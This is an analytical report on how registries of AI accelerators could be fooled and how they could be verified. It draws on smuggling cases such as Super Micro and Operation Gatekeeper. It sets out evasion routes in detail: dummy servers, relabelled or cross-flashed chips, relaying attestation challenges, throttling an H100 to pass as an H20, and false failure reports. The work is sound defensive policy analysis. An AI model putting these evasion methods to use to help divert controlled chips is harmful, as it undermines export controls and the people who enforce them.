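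The plea was part of a deal, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). In October, the terms of any cooperation were still secret, as Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* noted. EconoTimes later reported that the written agreement, which it dates to November 12, requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask him to. His sentencing is due on September 8, 2027.

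Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun's plea does not establish what Liaw knew. A seller might call an audit result "spectacular" simply because a big customer had passed, and a jury would have to weigh that message against the others. Sun's testimony could matter a great deal, though a defense lawyer would point out that he wants a shorter sentence.

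No jury has tested any of this yet. In June, the court delayed Liaw's trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defense (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). EconoTimes wrote on December 1 that Liaw was due in court on May 3, 2027, so the trial may have moved again. Chang is in Taiwan and has not appeared in court.

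Super Micro maintains that the defendants deceived it. In August it announced that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, Constantin reports. It also disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies, and dismissed some of them, according to Fortune (2026). A registry that relied on the seller to vouch for where its servers had gone would be relying partly on people in those departments, whose jobs depend on the customer continuing to buy.

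### One server and three stand-ins

The August audit and the December visit both involved boxes and labels. The example of a single server shows how much more convincing the false parts would have had to be to pass other checks.

Suppose a company has registered a server with eight H100s. The registry has eight entries, each with a board serial number and the public half of that GPU's device key, and it also holds the serial number of the chassis. The company has sold the server to a buyer in China, and an inspection is due. It could present one of the following:

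- an empty case with the right sticker on it;
- a working server with eight older A100s, which someone has remarked as H100s;
- the same server with its A100s cross-flashed, so that they also report the H100's device ID.

Nvidia's firmware signatures may well make the cross-flashed server impossible. The example assumes the company selling the server has found a way around them, because a registry's operators should know what would happen if someone did.

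| Check | Empty case | Remarked A100s | Cross-flashed A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker count | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Power-on | Fails, unless it has a small computer and fans inside | Passes | Passes |
| Software query, through the company's own software | Fails, unless a small computer inside returns false answers | Passes only if the company alters the software | Passes on model name |
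| Software query, with the inspector's software | Fails | Fails | Passes on model name |
| Signed challenge, compared with the registered keys | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An inspector who only counts stickers cannot tell the three apart, so the company would choose the empty case to save money. Remarking the A100s would be wasted effort unless the inspector planned to remove the heat sinks and read the engravings.

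In a power-on test, the inspector checks that the server starts. The A100s will start without any trickery, since they are real accelerators in a real server. They are expensive, although a company that has replaced its old A100s with H100s might have some to spare. A cheaper option is to put an ordinary small computer in the empty case, with fans, lights and a login screen. It would be quieter than an eight-GPU server at full load, but an inspector who had never heard one might not notice.

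The result of a software query depends mostly on who controls the software. If the company runs the query on its own machine and sends the output to the registry, the small computer in the empty case can return eight H100 model names and the eight registered serial numbers without having a GPU. A remote query without signatures can therefore be weaker than a visit, because an inspector on site could open the case.

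If an inspector starts the server from her own drive, the remarked A100s report that they are A100s, despite the engraving. The cross-flashed A100s still report that they are H100s, so this is the only check in the table for which cross-flashing would be worth the trouble. The company would also have to rewrite the serial number stored on each board, because a careful inspector would check those too. A company that had kept the original H100 boards after removing their GPUs would already have the right labels, but the boards could not respond to a query without working GPUs.

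In a signed challenge, the registry checks each GPU's signature on a random number against the public key in that GPU's entry. None of the three stand-ins can pass by itself, because none holds the registered device keys.

Without the comparison with the registered key, a challenge might confirm only that Nvidia had certified each GPU as a genuine H100. The company could then borrow eight other H100s for the day, from a friendly firm or another of its own sites. One set of real servers could satisfy inspectors at several addresses in turn, much as the same dummies were allegedly used in both August and December.

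Even when a challenge checks the registered key, the signature proves only that the chip exists and has answered, not that it is in the case in front of the inspector. The company could have the small computer forward the random number to the real H100s in China and return their signatures, and the empty case would appear to pass the strictest check in the table. Over 3,000 kilometers of optical fiber, the round trip would add about 30 milliseconds, which a registry could notice only if it timed the reply and knew how long a GPU normally takes to sign. An inspector on site could cut off the server's network connection, including any wireless link, before sending the challenge.

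The company could also avoid the test by reporting that the server has broken down. But if eight GPUs all failed shortly before an inspection, inspectors would have good reason to remove the heat sinks and examine the chips more closely.

A company with a thousand servers would probably mix real ones and stand-ins, and an inspector's chance of finding a false one would depend on how many she tested and who chose them. Partial diversion appears to happen. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes. A holder who kept the other 56 would have plenty of genuine machines to show an inspector.

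### Copied, invented and closed entries

The Super Micro dummies are an example of substitution, in which something else replaces the registered chip. The entry is genuine and the registry's total stays correct, so someone would have to examine the hardware, not just the records, to detect the swap.

An entry can also be false because two or more chips share its identifier. A holder might register one H100 and put its serial number on four smuggled ones. If the five chips were in different rooms and an inspector visited each room on a different day, the inspector could tick the same entry five times. A holder might also send the original chip abroad with its number intact and leave behind a dummy with the same number. In both cases, the registry's operator could detect the duplicate by finding one number in two places at once. This would require both chips to report their locations, or inspectors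 to check both places before anyone could move a sticker between them.

A sticker costs almost nothing to reproduce, but a device key is much harder to copy because the secret must be extracted from the die. A single extraction would still be very damaging, because a program holding the secret could sign challenges from any number of machines, none of which would need a GPU.

Some entries could refer to chips that never existed. A front company could invent entries so that it has identities ready for smuggled chips that arrive later. If a treaty required a country to destroy a certain number of accelerators, the country could declare imaginary ones and crush dummies in their place. Each invented entry would, however, give inspectors another chip to look for.

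Whether a false part could be registered under an invented serial number depends on who creates the entries. If holders report their own chips, a plausible serial number may be enough, and the sellers who supplied GAO with parts bearing nonexistent numbers would presumably supply labels as well. If the manufacturer creates each entry when it makes the chip, an invented number will have no production record. A smuggler would then need help from inside the factory or have to copy real numbers instead.

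The easiest deception may be to get the entry closed. A holder reports that a chip has failed and been scrapped, or that it has gone back to the manufacturer, and the registry stops looking for it. The holder needs a dummy chip only if the registry asks to see the remains.

High failure rates would make false failure reports harder to detect. Suppose a company has 10,000 registered accelerators and the registry expects about 5 percent to fail in a year. If only 2 percent fail and the company reports 5 percent, it can sell 300 working chips without arousing suspicion. To detect this, the registry would have to compare the company's reports with those of similar data centers, and if many of them were doing the same thing, the expected rate would be wrong.

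Proof of destruction helps only if someone identifies the chip first. Crushed silicon from an A100 looks much like crushed silicon from an H100, so a video of the shredding proves very little about which chip was destroyed. An inspector could read the package code and engraving beforehand and, if the chip still works, send it a signed challenge. A dead chip can't respond, so the registry would have to rely on markings, which forgers can change, and on the manufacturer's production records.

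Returns are easier to check because the manufacturer can confirm them. The registry could keep the entry open until the manufacturer confirmed that it had received the chip and matched it to its records. The manufacturer would have to inspect the chip carefully, since a holder could send back a dead GPU with altered markings and keep the working one. A warranty replacement should get its own entry, because if it took over the old chip's entry, the registry would lose track of the old chip.

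Transfers between companies can also hide a chip. A holder might report a sale to a firm that soon dissolves, leaving an entry with a real identifier but no owner for inspectors to visit. The chip is genuine, so laboratory tests couldn't help, but the registry loses track of it just as it would after a false scrap report.

### Copied numbers on mobile phones

Governments and network operators already run registers of this kind for mobile phones. Every phone has a 15-digit number called an IMEI. The first eight digits identify the model, the next six the unit, and the last is a check digit that catches typing errors. The phone sends its IMEI when it joins a network, and the operator can look it up in a list of stolen or unauthorized phones.

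The network receives a phone's IMEI but no proof that the number belongs to that phone. On many models, someone with the right software can change the IMEI, just as someone who controls a server can change the serial numbers it reports. Thieves do this to get stolen phones around blocklists, and makers of cheap or counterfeit phones have used one IMEI for a whole batch to save effort.

In 2017, India's telecommunications department described a case in which 18,000 handsets shared an IMEI number. In 2020, police in Meerut, India, examined an officer's phone that still didn't work properly after a repair, and found more than 13,500 phones in use with the same IMEI. They opened a case against Vivo, the phone's brand, and its service center. A register that counted IMEIs would have counted each group as one phone.

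Blocking the shared number cuts off people who bought their phones in good faith, including the owner of whichever phone had the number first, so regulators have looked for gentler methods. When India ordered operators in 2009 to stop serving phones without a valid IMEI, the industry set up a scheme in which shops wrote valid numbers into customers' phones. This kept people connected, but it also meant that an IMEI no longer had to come from the factory.

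India later focused on the supply of IMEI numbers. Rules issued in 2017 prohibited tampering with an IMEI, and since January 2023 manufacturers have had to register the number of every handset made in India with the government before its first sale. Registration exposes invented numbers, which are missing from the manufacturers' lists, but it is much less effective against numbers copied from registered phones, because those are on the lists.

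Turkey, which set up a central register in 2006, dealt with copied IMEIs by pairing them with phone numbers. When several phones had the same IMEI, the register could tie that IMEI to particular subscribers' phone numbers, so that only those subscribers got service on phones with that IMEI. A chip registry could do something similar by recording which device key belongs with which board and chassis, and asking for an explanation whenever the combination changed.

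Accelerators have some advantages over phones here. There are far fewer of them, far fewer companies make them, and each is valuable enough to justify individual attention. H100s also have device keys, while a phone's IMEI is only a number in memory.

Phone registers have an advantage that a chip registry would lack, because a phone is of little use until it joins a network, and it must send its IMEI to join. The police in Meerut could count 13,500 phones because all of them had connected to a network that recorded their IMEIs. An H100 in a Chinese data center can train AI models for years without connecting to anything outside the building. If a dummy in Malaysia carried the same serial number, the registry would receive reports only about the dummy, so no duplicate would appear.

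## How controlled chips are passed off as uncontrolled goods

A smuggler needs a stand-in for a missing chip only if a registry already lists that chip. If the smuggler can pass the chip off as another product before anyone registers it, the registry has no entry for it and inspectors have no reason to look for it. The law classifies a chip by its performance, but the people who handle the box rarely measure that and rely on the label and documents instead.

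### How the rules score a chip

American export rules give each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations the chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rules use whichever bit length gives the highest score. The server version of the H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

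989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Eight-bit arithmetic gives the same score, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the numbers because they are zero. The rules count performance without the shortcut, so the figure used for the score is half as large.

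The H20, the reduced model for China, does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16, or just under 2,400.

The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. This measure covers small, fast chips that a buyer could combine to get around a limit on each chip's TPP.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Performance density |
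|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 |

A chip belongs to the strictest class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Both limits appear in O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement in a smuggling case. The A100 only just exceeds both limits.

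A lower class, 3A090.b, starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 falls just short of both thresholds, and Nvidia evidently designed it that way. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20, which is close to the 6.7 ratio between their TPPs.

Export controls are looser for gaming chips. If a maker neither designs nor markets a chip for data centers, it only has to keep the chip's total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800. The RTX 4090 is over this limit at about 5,300, and the RTX 4090 D, which has 14 fewer processing blocks, is under it at about 4,700.

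BIS has changed the criteria several times. The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia reduced the H800's chip-to-chip data rate and kept selling to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate condition and added a performance density criterion. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a license for China because of how fast it moves data to memory and to other chips. A low TPP therefore no longer guarantees that a chip is free of controls.

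Anyone sending a 3A090.a chip to China needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which until this year reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed that policy on January 15. BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a bandwidth of 4,800, but its newer B200 does not because its TPP is about 36,000. The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips re-exported to China from a third country and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

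For years, many smugglers named a destination that needed no license, but that is getting harder. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips would need export licenses for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes.

A new label changes none of these scores. It can only change what a customs officer believes is in the box.

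### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* names three men. Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty on October 10 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The other two, Fanyue "Tom" Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty.

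Hsu's part was buying the chips. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. According to The Wire China, his plea agreement covers a plan to buy more than 7,000 GPUs from the computer maker Lenovo. The first order, costing $10.8 million, was for 60 H100 baseboards, large circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

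He next ordered 300 baseboards, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents intercepted the first shipment of 32 in Atlanta in February 2025, so the $160 million is not the value of what reached China. O'Neill puts Hsu's actual purchases from the supplier at $60 million or more.

Court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part. The company told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork.

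After Atlanta, the chips went through warehouses around New York. The allegations about what happened there come from O'Neill and from Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a statement by another BIS agent. No jury has yet considered either account.

Gong, who owned a technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly hired workers to relabel the boards. The warehouse's operator knew them as engineers who came to test and inspect the goods. The workers got instructions in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses." One member asked for a GPU's measurements so that one label would cover the barcode and another the Nvidia trademark. On April 29, 2025, Gong told the group to expect 60 units, apparently baseboards, which would hold 480 GPUs if full. That evening, someone reported that they had finished all 60.

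The new labels carried the brand name SANDKYAN, which O'Neill believes is made up because online searches found no such company. They described the boards as adapter modules or adapter groups and had their own barcodes and part numbers. Some gave the country of origin as China and others as Taiwan. The cartons also got new serial numbers, and fresh tape covered the anti-tampering tape.

An undercover agent visited the New Jersey warehouse on May 12 and asked one of the workers why they were changing the labels. The worker said it was for "export purposes" and that they had better not discuss the details.

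From March 12 until at least May 13, a New York shipping company filed export declarations that matched the stickers, listing "adapter" goods bound for an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport. The company declared that the goods needed no license and left the export classification blank. The listed American exporter was a Colorado company whose address was a shared office where nobody had heard of it. Agents believe that the 23 "Sandkyan" adapter groups on one bill of lading, sold to a Hong Kong logistics company, were GPUs.

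BIS removed the goods, worth about $30.3 million, on May 13. They included 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards, 31 servers and 14 boxes of H200s. The agents also listed 23 Nvidia baseboards that they couldn't identify, describing them as of "unknown part and model due to label modifications."

The smugglers thought a thief had taken the shipment, and one of them offered the undercover agent $1 million for its return, but they insisted on inspecting it first. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-center company, allegedly arranged for six people to do so. The inspectors brought photographs of the boards with both Nvidia and SANDKYAN labels to help them recognize the goods. The money arrived in a government bank account that day, and BIS detained the shipment when trucks came for the chips the next morning.

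### A second shipment without the SANDKYAN labels

Meanwhile, Yuan's office in Virginia was storing 85 A100s. A member of the network asked an employee there to cut off the Nvidia labels and repackage the chips. The employee, who was secretly helping investigators, said Yuan allowed the removal but did not want the false labels added because they would look suspicious. A package of several hundred SANDKYAN labels still arrived from Hong Kong.

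Agents followed the chips to a New Jersey warehouse whose employees said they handled only imports. By then, someone had labeled the chips as contactor controllers, a type of electrical switchgear. The packing slip listed the buyer as a German company, which one of the alleged conspirators had registered at a German consulate in China. After the agents' visit, the destination changed to Taiwan and the description of the goods changed to "PCIE modules," a broad term for parts that plug into a computer's standard expansion slots. Many such parts need no license, but the label was wrong because this version of the A100 mounts on a baseboard and does not fit those slots. BIS had already detained the shipment when the network answered its request for documents with a "PCIE Module Catalogue." Agents opened all 26 boxes on June 10.

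### How the cases stand

Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could shorten his sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. He faces up to ten years on the smuggling charge and five on the other charge. His sentencing was due on February 18, 2026.

A change in government policy complicated the case against Gong and Yuan. On the day prosecutors announced the charges, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026), the judge ordered the Justice Department in June 2026 to give the defense internal White House communications about the change, having indicated that a refusal would justify dismissing the case. He withdrew the order on June 15 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia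 Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). By early December, no sentence for Hsu or verdict for Gong and Yuan had been widely reported.

The policy change doesn't make the earlier exports legal. Even now, exporting an H200 to China requires a license, and BIS found no license or application for any of the detained goods.

### False papers and false brands

False paperwork is the cheapest way to disguise controlled chips, and it may be all a smuggler needs. The papers can name the product correctly and misstate only the buyer or destination. EconoTimes describes a Tampa case in which the supposed buyer of the GPUs was a real-estate firm that had never completed a property deal, and a Los Angeles case in which the shipments were marked for Malaysia or Singapore.

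Some smugglers don't hide the chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so it would have missed any GPU declared as an adapter.

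Declaring a GPU as an adapter works unless someone opens the box, and customs officers can open only a small share of boxes, which they choose partly based on the paperwork. O'Neill describes leaving the classification blank as a known tactic, but exporters of ordinary goods often have no classification number to enter. A blank field might still be a useful warning sign, but flagging every one would produce constant false alarms.

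A false brand protects the shipment if an officer does open the box. It costs only a few sheets of stickers and some labor, and convincing part numbers are easy to print, as GAO found when it ordered parts whose numbers it had made up. But the disguise is superficial. The workers removed some Nvidia labels but stuck new ones over other codes, which an officer could uncover with a fingernail. Anyone who has seen a picture of an H200 baseboard could also still recognize one. Yuan's alleged worry about the labels was sensible, because a brand that no search engine can find may attract more attention than an unlabeled board.

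Neither disguise requires altering the electronics. If an officer had connected a SANDKYAN board to a suitable server, the server would presumably have identified the board's GPUs as H200s.

### Declaring a chip as a weaker model

A more ambitious smuggler could declare the chip as an Nvidia GPU but give the wrong model, such as calling an H100 an H20. The two have the same die, so a false label and matching carton might fool even an inspector who knows the hardware. Prosecutors don't accuse anyone in Operation Gatekeeper or the Super Micro case of doing this. The lack of such accusations is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a shipment that passed under a false model name would look like an ordinary sale.

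A disguised chip is much harder to pass off once someone switches it on. An H100 reports its own device ID, and the smuggler can't edit the firmware to change that ID without breaking Nvidia's signature. Genuine H20 firmware would probably not run on an H100, just as firmware from the RTX 5070 Ti failed on an RTX 5070.

Permanently disabling part of a chip doesn't help the smuggler either, because a useful disguise has to be reversible. Burning out 54 of an H100's 132 working blocks would make it a convincing H20, but would also destroy the performance the buyer in China is paying for.

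The smuggler could instead slow the chip down temporarily. Owners can lower a GPU's clock speed with ordinary software, without changing the signed firmware. To match an H20's arithmetic speed, an H100 would have to run at about 15 percent of its normal clock speed. It would still have 132 working blocks, though, and 80 gigabytes of memory where an H20 normally has 96. The setting would also have to persist when the chip is moved to another computer, and such settings often don't.

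Declaring a controlled chip as an H20 also gains a smuggler little, since the H20 now needs a license for China too. Gaming cards offer a better opportunity, because an RTX 4090 looks much like an RTX 4090 D and only the 4090 exceeds the 4,800 limit. An examiner could still tell them apart by counting the working blocks.

In the next generation, counting blocks can't distinguish the RTX 5090 D, another model for China, from the RTX 5090, because both have 170. Nvidia instead slowed the 5090 D's AI arithmetic, which reduced the TPP from about 6,700 to 4,750. If firmware rather than fuses enforces that limit, a buyer might eventually remove it, as hobbyists did with many of the limits on the CMP 170HX. The exporter would have declared the card truthfully, because it would become a controlled chip only after it arrived.

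### What a laboratory would find

The January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment of chips before it leaves the United States under the case-by-case policy, and to certify that the performance figures in the license application are accurate. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale.

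The laboratory has to confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, speed of data exchange with other chips, and amount of memory in the package are each "at or below" the declared specification. This is the right test for catching a strong chip labeled as a weak one, though a normal buyer would check the opposite, that the chip does not fall short of its specification.

Suppose an exporter had a license for H200s and put some B200s in the shipment. A B200 moves data to and from memory at about 8,000 gigabytes a second, compared with the H200's 4,800. It also has two large dies in its package, so a technician would probably notice it before running anything.

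A deliberately slowed chip is harder to detect. An H100 running at 15 percent of its speed would pass as an H20 on all four figures, because its memory is smaller and slower than the H20's and the rule's "at or below" wording allows that. The rules define TPP by the chip's theoretical maximum, so a careful laboratory would reset the clock speed and count the working blocks before calculating TPP. But the rule does not specify a method, and a laboratory that only ran a benchmark on the chip as it arrived could certify the wrong number. The exporter must declare the chip's peak power consumption, which would be a useful cross-check, but the laboratory does not have to confirm it.

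The laboratory may also test a sample instead of every chip, but it has to choose the sample itself. L-3's memory chips were tested using a sample the supplier had picked, which was a mistake. Even a random sample can miss a small number of false chips. If 20 chips in a batch of 1,000 were false and the laboratory tested 30 at random, it would miss all 20 about 54 percent of the time. It would almost certainly catch a smuggler who replaced half the batch.

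The rule doesn't require the laboratory to record serial numbers or device keys, or to seal the boxes afterward. The certificate therefore covers a shipment's performance on the day of the test, and someone could replace the chips between the laboratory and the airport. When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described the testing as covering "performance and security," but the rule gives the laboratory only performance criteria.

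CNAS (2026) considers the rule's safeguards, including the testing, almost entirely unenforceable. That seems too harsh on the testing requirement, because BIS can easily see whether an exporter has submitted a certificate. The bigger limitation is that only exporters who apply for a license need the test. Nobody would have tested the SANDKYAN boards, because their shippers declared that the boards needed no license.

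### Starting the record at the factory

A registry that begins at the border has the same weakness. It creates an entry when an exporter declares a controlled chip, so a chip declared as an adapter never gets one. Because no existing entry goes missing, the registry's operator has no reason to suspect anything. Declaring a false model may be worse, because the registry will record that model and every later check will compare the chip with it.

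If the manufacturer creates a chip's registry entry, the entry exists before anyone can disguise the chip. If each of the 60 baseboards in Hsu's first order held eight H100s, a factory registry would have had 480 entries for them. Lenovo would have reported the sale, and the entries would have moved to Hao Global. Relabeling the boards in New York would not have closed any entries, so the registry's operator would eventually have asked Hao Global or its supposed American customer to produce 480 GPUs.

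Hsu would then have needed to account for the missing chips, such as by using dummy servers, as in the Super Micro case, or falsely reporting that the chips had failed. A smuggler facing a factory registry has to get the real chip across the border and also keep its entry looking normal. Either task may be easy alone, but the deception has to last for as long as the registry keeps checking.

The factory's records would also help identify goods that agents have seized. The SANDKYAN stickers could not alter the device keys inside the H200s. If those GPUs still worked, BIS could have had each one produce a signature and used it to look up the GPU's model and first buyer, even for the 23 boards that its agents couldn't identify. The records could also be used to detect a false model declaration, because Nvidia knows which dies it sold as H100s and which as H20s.

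The registry that the Chip Security Act would allow has this weakness because it would cover only exported chips. Lenovo's sale to Hao Global was domestic on paper, so the chips would not have been in that registry when they reached the warehouses. To include them, Congress would have to make American companies report chips they buy and use at home, which demands much more than an export rule and would probably meet more resistance.

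A factory registry would still be slow to detect missing chips if it relied on occasional inspections. Hsu ordered his first boards in October 2024, and the courier collected them in November. A yearly check might not have found them missing until long after they reached Hong Kong, when a shell company could already have closed. The registry would work better if the seller had to confirm the final user before releasing the chips, or if the chips had to report from the declared address soon after delivery.

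A chip registry would also have to deal with accelerators already sold. Nvidia could create entries for H100s from its production records, but those entries would show only where each chip started. Holders would have to report where it went after that. Anyone who had smuggled a chip would have good reason not to report it, and the first buyer might no longer exist.

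## Which checks catch which false parts

A factory record is useful only if an inspector can tell whether it describes the part in front of her. Her checks range from reading the label, which takes almost no effort, to comparing the chip's electrical quirks with measurements the maker took before selling it. More demanding checks are not always better. A laboratory can spend days on a chip and miss a substitution that checking a signed message would reveal in seconds.

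### Labels, cases and software queries

Scanning a label takes seconds and shows only that the expected number is present. It catches holders who have made no effort to fake the label and can reveal that two items carry the same number, but a copied or transferred sticker can defeat it.

A regulator can avoid travel costs by having the holder film the equipment. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers video easier to stage than a visit, for example with AI-generated footage. An auditor can make staging harder by directing the camera herself.

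An inspector who opens the case can see immediately whether it is empty. If a technician also removes the heat sinks, the inspector can read the engravings and package codes and look for the shifted barcodes and misplaced capacitors that exposed several fake RTX 4090s. The server has to be off during the inspection. If a data center rents out its GPUs for $2 an hour each, turning off an eight-GPU server for three hours loses $48 in revenue. The technician's time and the risk of damaging a board probably matter more. A skilled forger can defeat a visual check unless the inspector uses a microscope.

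In a few minutes, an inspector can switch the server on and use software to read the device ID, serial numbers, amount of memory and number of working blocks. She should start the server from her own drive, with the network disconnected, so that the holder's software can't supply the answers. The block count is better evidence than the model name, which cross-flashing can change.

### Speed tests

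A benchmark gives the GPU a job and times it. Suppose the inspector has it multiply two square grids of random numbers (matrices), each with 65,536 rows and columns. The job takes about

2 × 65,536³ ≈ 563 trillion operations

At their official 16-bit speeds, an H100 would finish in about 0.57 seconds, an A100 in 1.8 and an H20 in 3.8. Real chips run somewhat slower, but the three models' times are too far apart to mistake one model for another.

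The inspector also needs to check that the answer is right, since a fake could wait half a second and return nonsense. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to do this in 1977. If the GPU returns C as the product of matrices A and B, the inspector picks a random list of numbers, r, and computes both A(Br) and Cr. If C is wrong, the two results will usually differ, and repeating the test with a new r soon makes a missed error very unlikely. Each repetition takes about 26 billion operations, which an ordinary laptop can manage. With 16-bit arithmetic, she has to allow for small rounding differences.

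A holder could cheat by splitting the job among several weaker GPUs, because four A100s together are faster than one H100. The inspector can prevent this by testing all eight GPUs in a server at the same time. Disconnecting the network stops the holder from sending the job to real H100s elsewhere.

Even a genuine benchmark result identifies only the chip's model, so any working H100 would pass, including a borrowed one. A benchmark is also poor at catching a strong chip disguised as a weak one, since the holder can slow the chip down beforehand.

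### X-ray and laboratory examination

Laboratories that look for counterfeit parts have a common set of methods in SAE AS6171, a standard that the engineering society SAE International first published in 2016. The laboratory chooses its tests according to how much harm a counterfeit could do and how likely one is. Several of the methods would work on an accelerator:

- **Microscopy** shows sanding marks, uneven lettering and traces of an earlier engraving.
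- **X-ray imaging** shows what is inside the package without opening it. A block of plastic or metal would look quite different from a silicon die with thousands of tiny solder bumps beneath it.
- **X-ray fluorescence** identifies the metals on a surface, because each element gives off X-rays of its own particular energies. It can reveal that someone has replaced the factory's solder with another kind.
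- **Acoustic microscopy** uses ultrasound to find gaps between layers. Overheating can cause these gaps when a workshop moves a GPU to another board.
- **Opening the package** lets the laboratory compare the circuits on the die with those of a known genuine chip, but usually destroys the part.
- **Electrical testing** measures whether the part performs as its markings say it should.

Silicon also lets some infrared light through, so a laboratory can sometimes photograph a GPU's circuits from the back of the die without destroying it. These images would distinguish a GA102 from an AD102 even if the engraving were false. They would be much less useful for telling an H100 from an H20, which share a die design. An electrical test of a working chip would distinguish those two more easily.

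Most of this work requires removing the chip from the data center, and a destructive test ruins a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. Laboratories also need genuine samples for comparison, which for accelerators means getting help from the manufacturer or buying them at full price. These methods therefore make most sense for chips already under suspicion, especially dead ones, which no software test can identify.

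If someone replaces a registered H100 with another genuine H100, the substitute's silicon, solder and speed are all correct, so the benchmark will not detect the swap. The laboratory can establish only that the part is an H100, unless it has the registered chip's package code.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation can identify the individual chip. For an H100 in a registry, it would work as follows:

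1. **A fresh challenge.** The registry sends the GPU a random number that it has never used before. Without this, a holder could record one good answer and replay it after selling the chip. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a computing network that rejects any reply lacking the number it has just issued.
2. **A signature.** The GPU puts the number into a report, along with measurements of its firmware and settings, and signs the report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how this works on an H100. Only one small security processor on the chip can read the device key. The chip signs the report with a second key, which it derives from the secrets in its silicon.
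3. **A certificate check.** The registry verifies the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the company's software checks that the random number matches, that no certificate has expired or been revoked, and that the firmware measurements agree with Nvidia's reference values.
4. **A match to the factory record.** The result includes the hardware model and a unique identifier. The registry compares these with the entry that the manufacturer created. Nvidia's software does not do this, because it has no reason to know which chip the registry expects.

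An A100 remarked or cross-flashed as an H100 fails attestation because neither change puts an H100's key into the die. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model includes an attacker who may replace the vBIOS or physically remove the GPU. Edited firmware would change the measurements in the attestation report. Genuine firmware from another model might produce measurements that Nvidia recognizes, but the key would still belong to the wrong chip.

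Step 4 also catches a borrowed H100, which would pass the first three steps. It would reveal an H100 declared as an H20 if the manufacturer made the original entry.

The check takes little effort once the hardware supports it. The H100 has to be in confidential-computing mode, which takes effect only after the GPU resets, so switching it on for an inspection would interrupt whatever the chip was doing. Nvidia introduced the feature commercially with the H100's generation, so a registry could not count on it for A100s. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that it does not cover gaming cards either, and proposes identifying them by the timing of their memory instead.

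Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a report that Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own tracking software, supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two generations after the H100's. If so, a registry would need another way to query its H100s and H200s, the chips in the Operation Gatekeeper case.

### Stolen keys and relayed answers

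Attestation fails if an attacker extracts the device key, because any computer could then sign in the chip's name.

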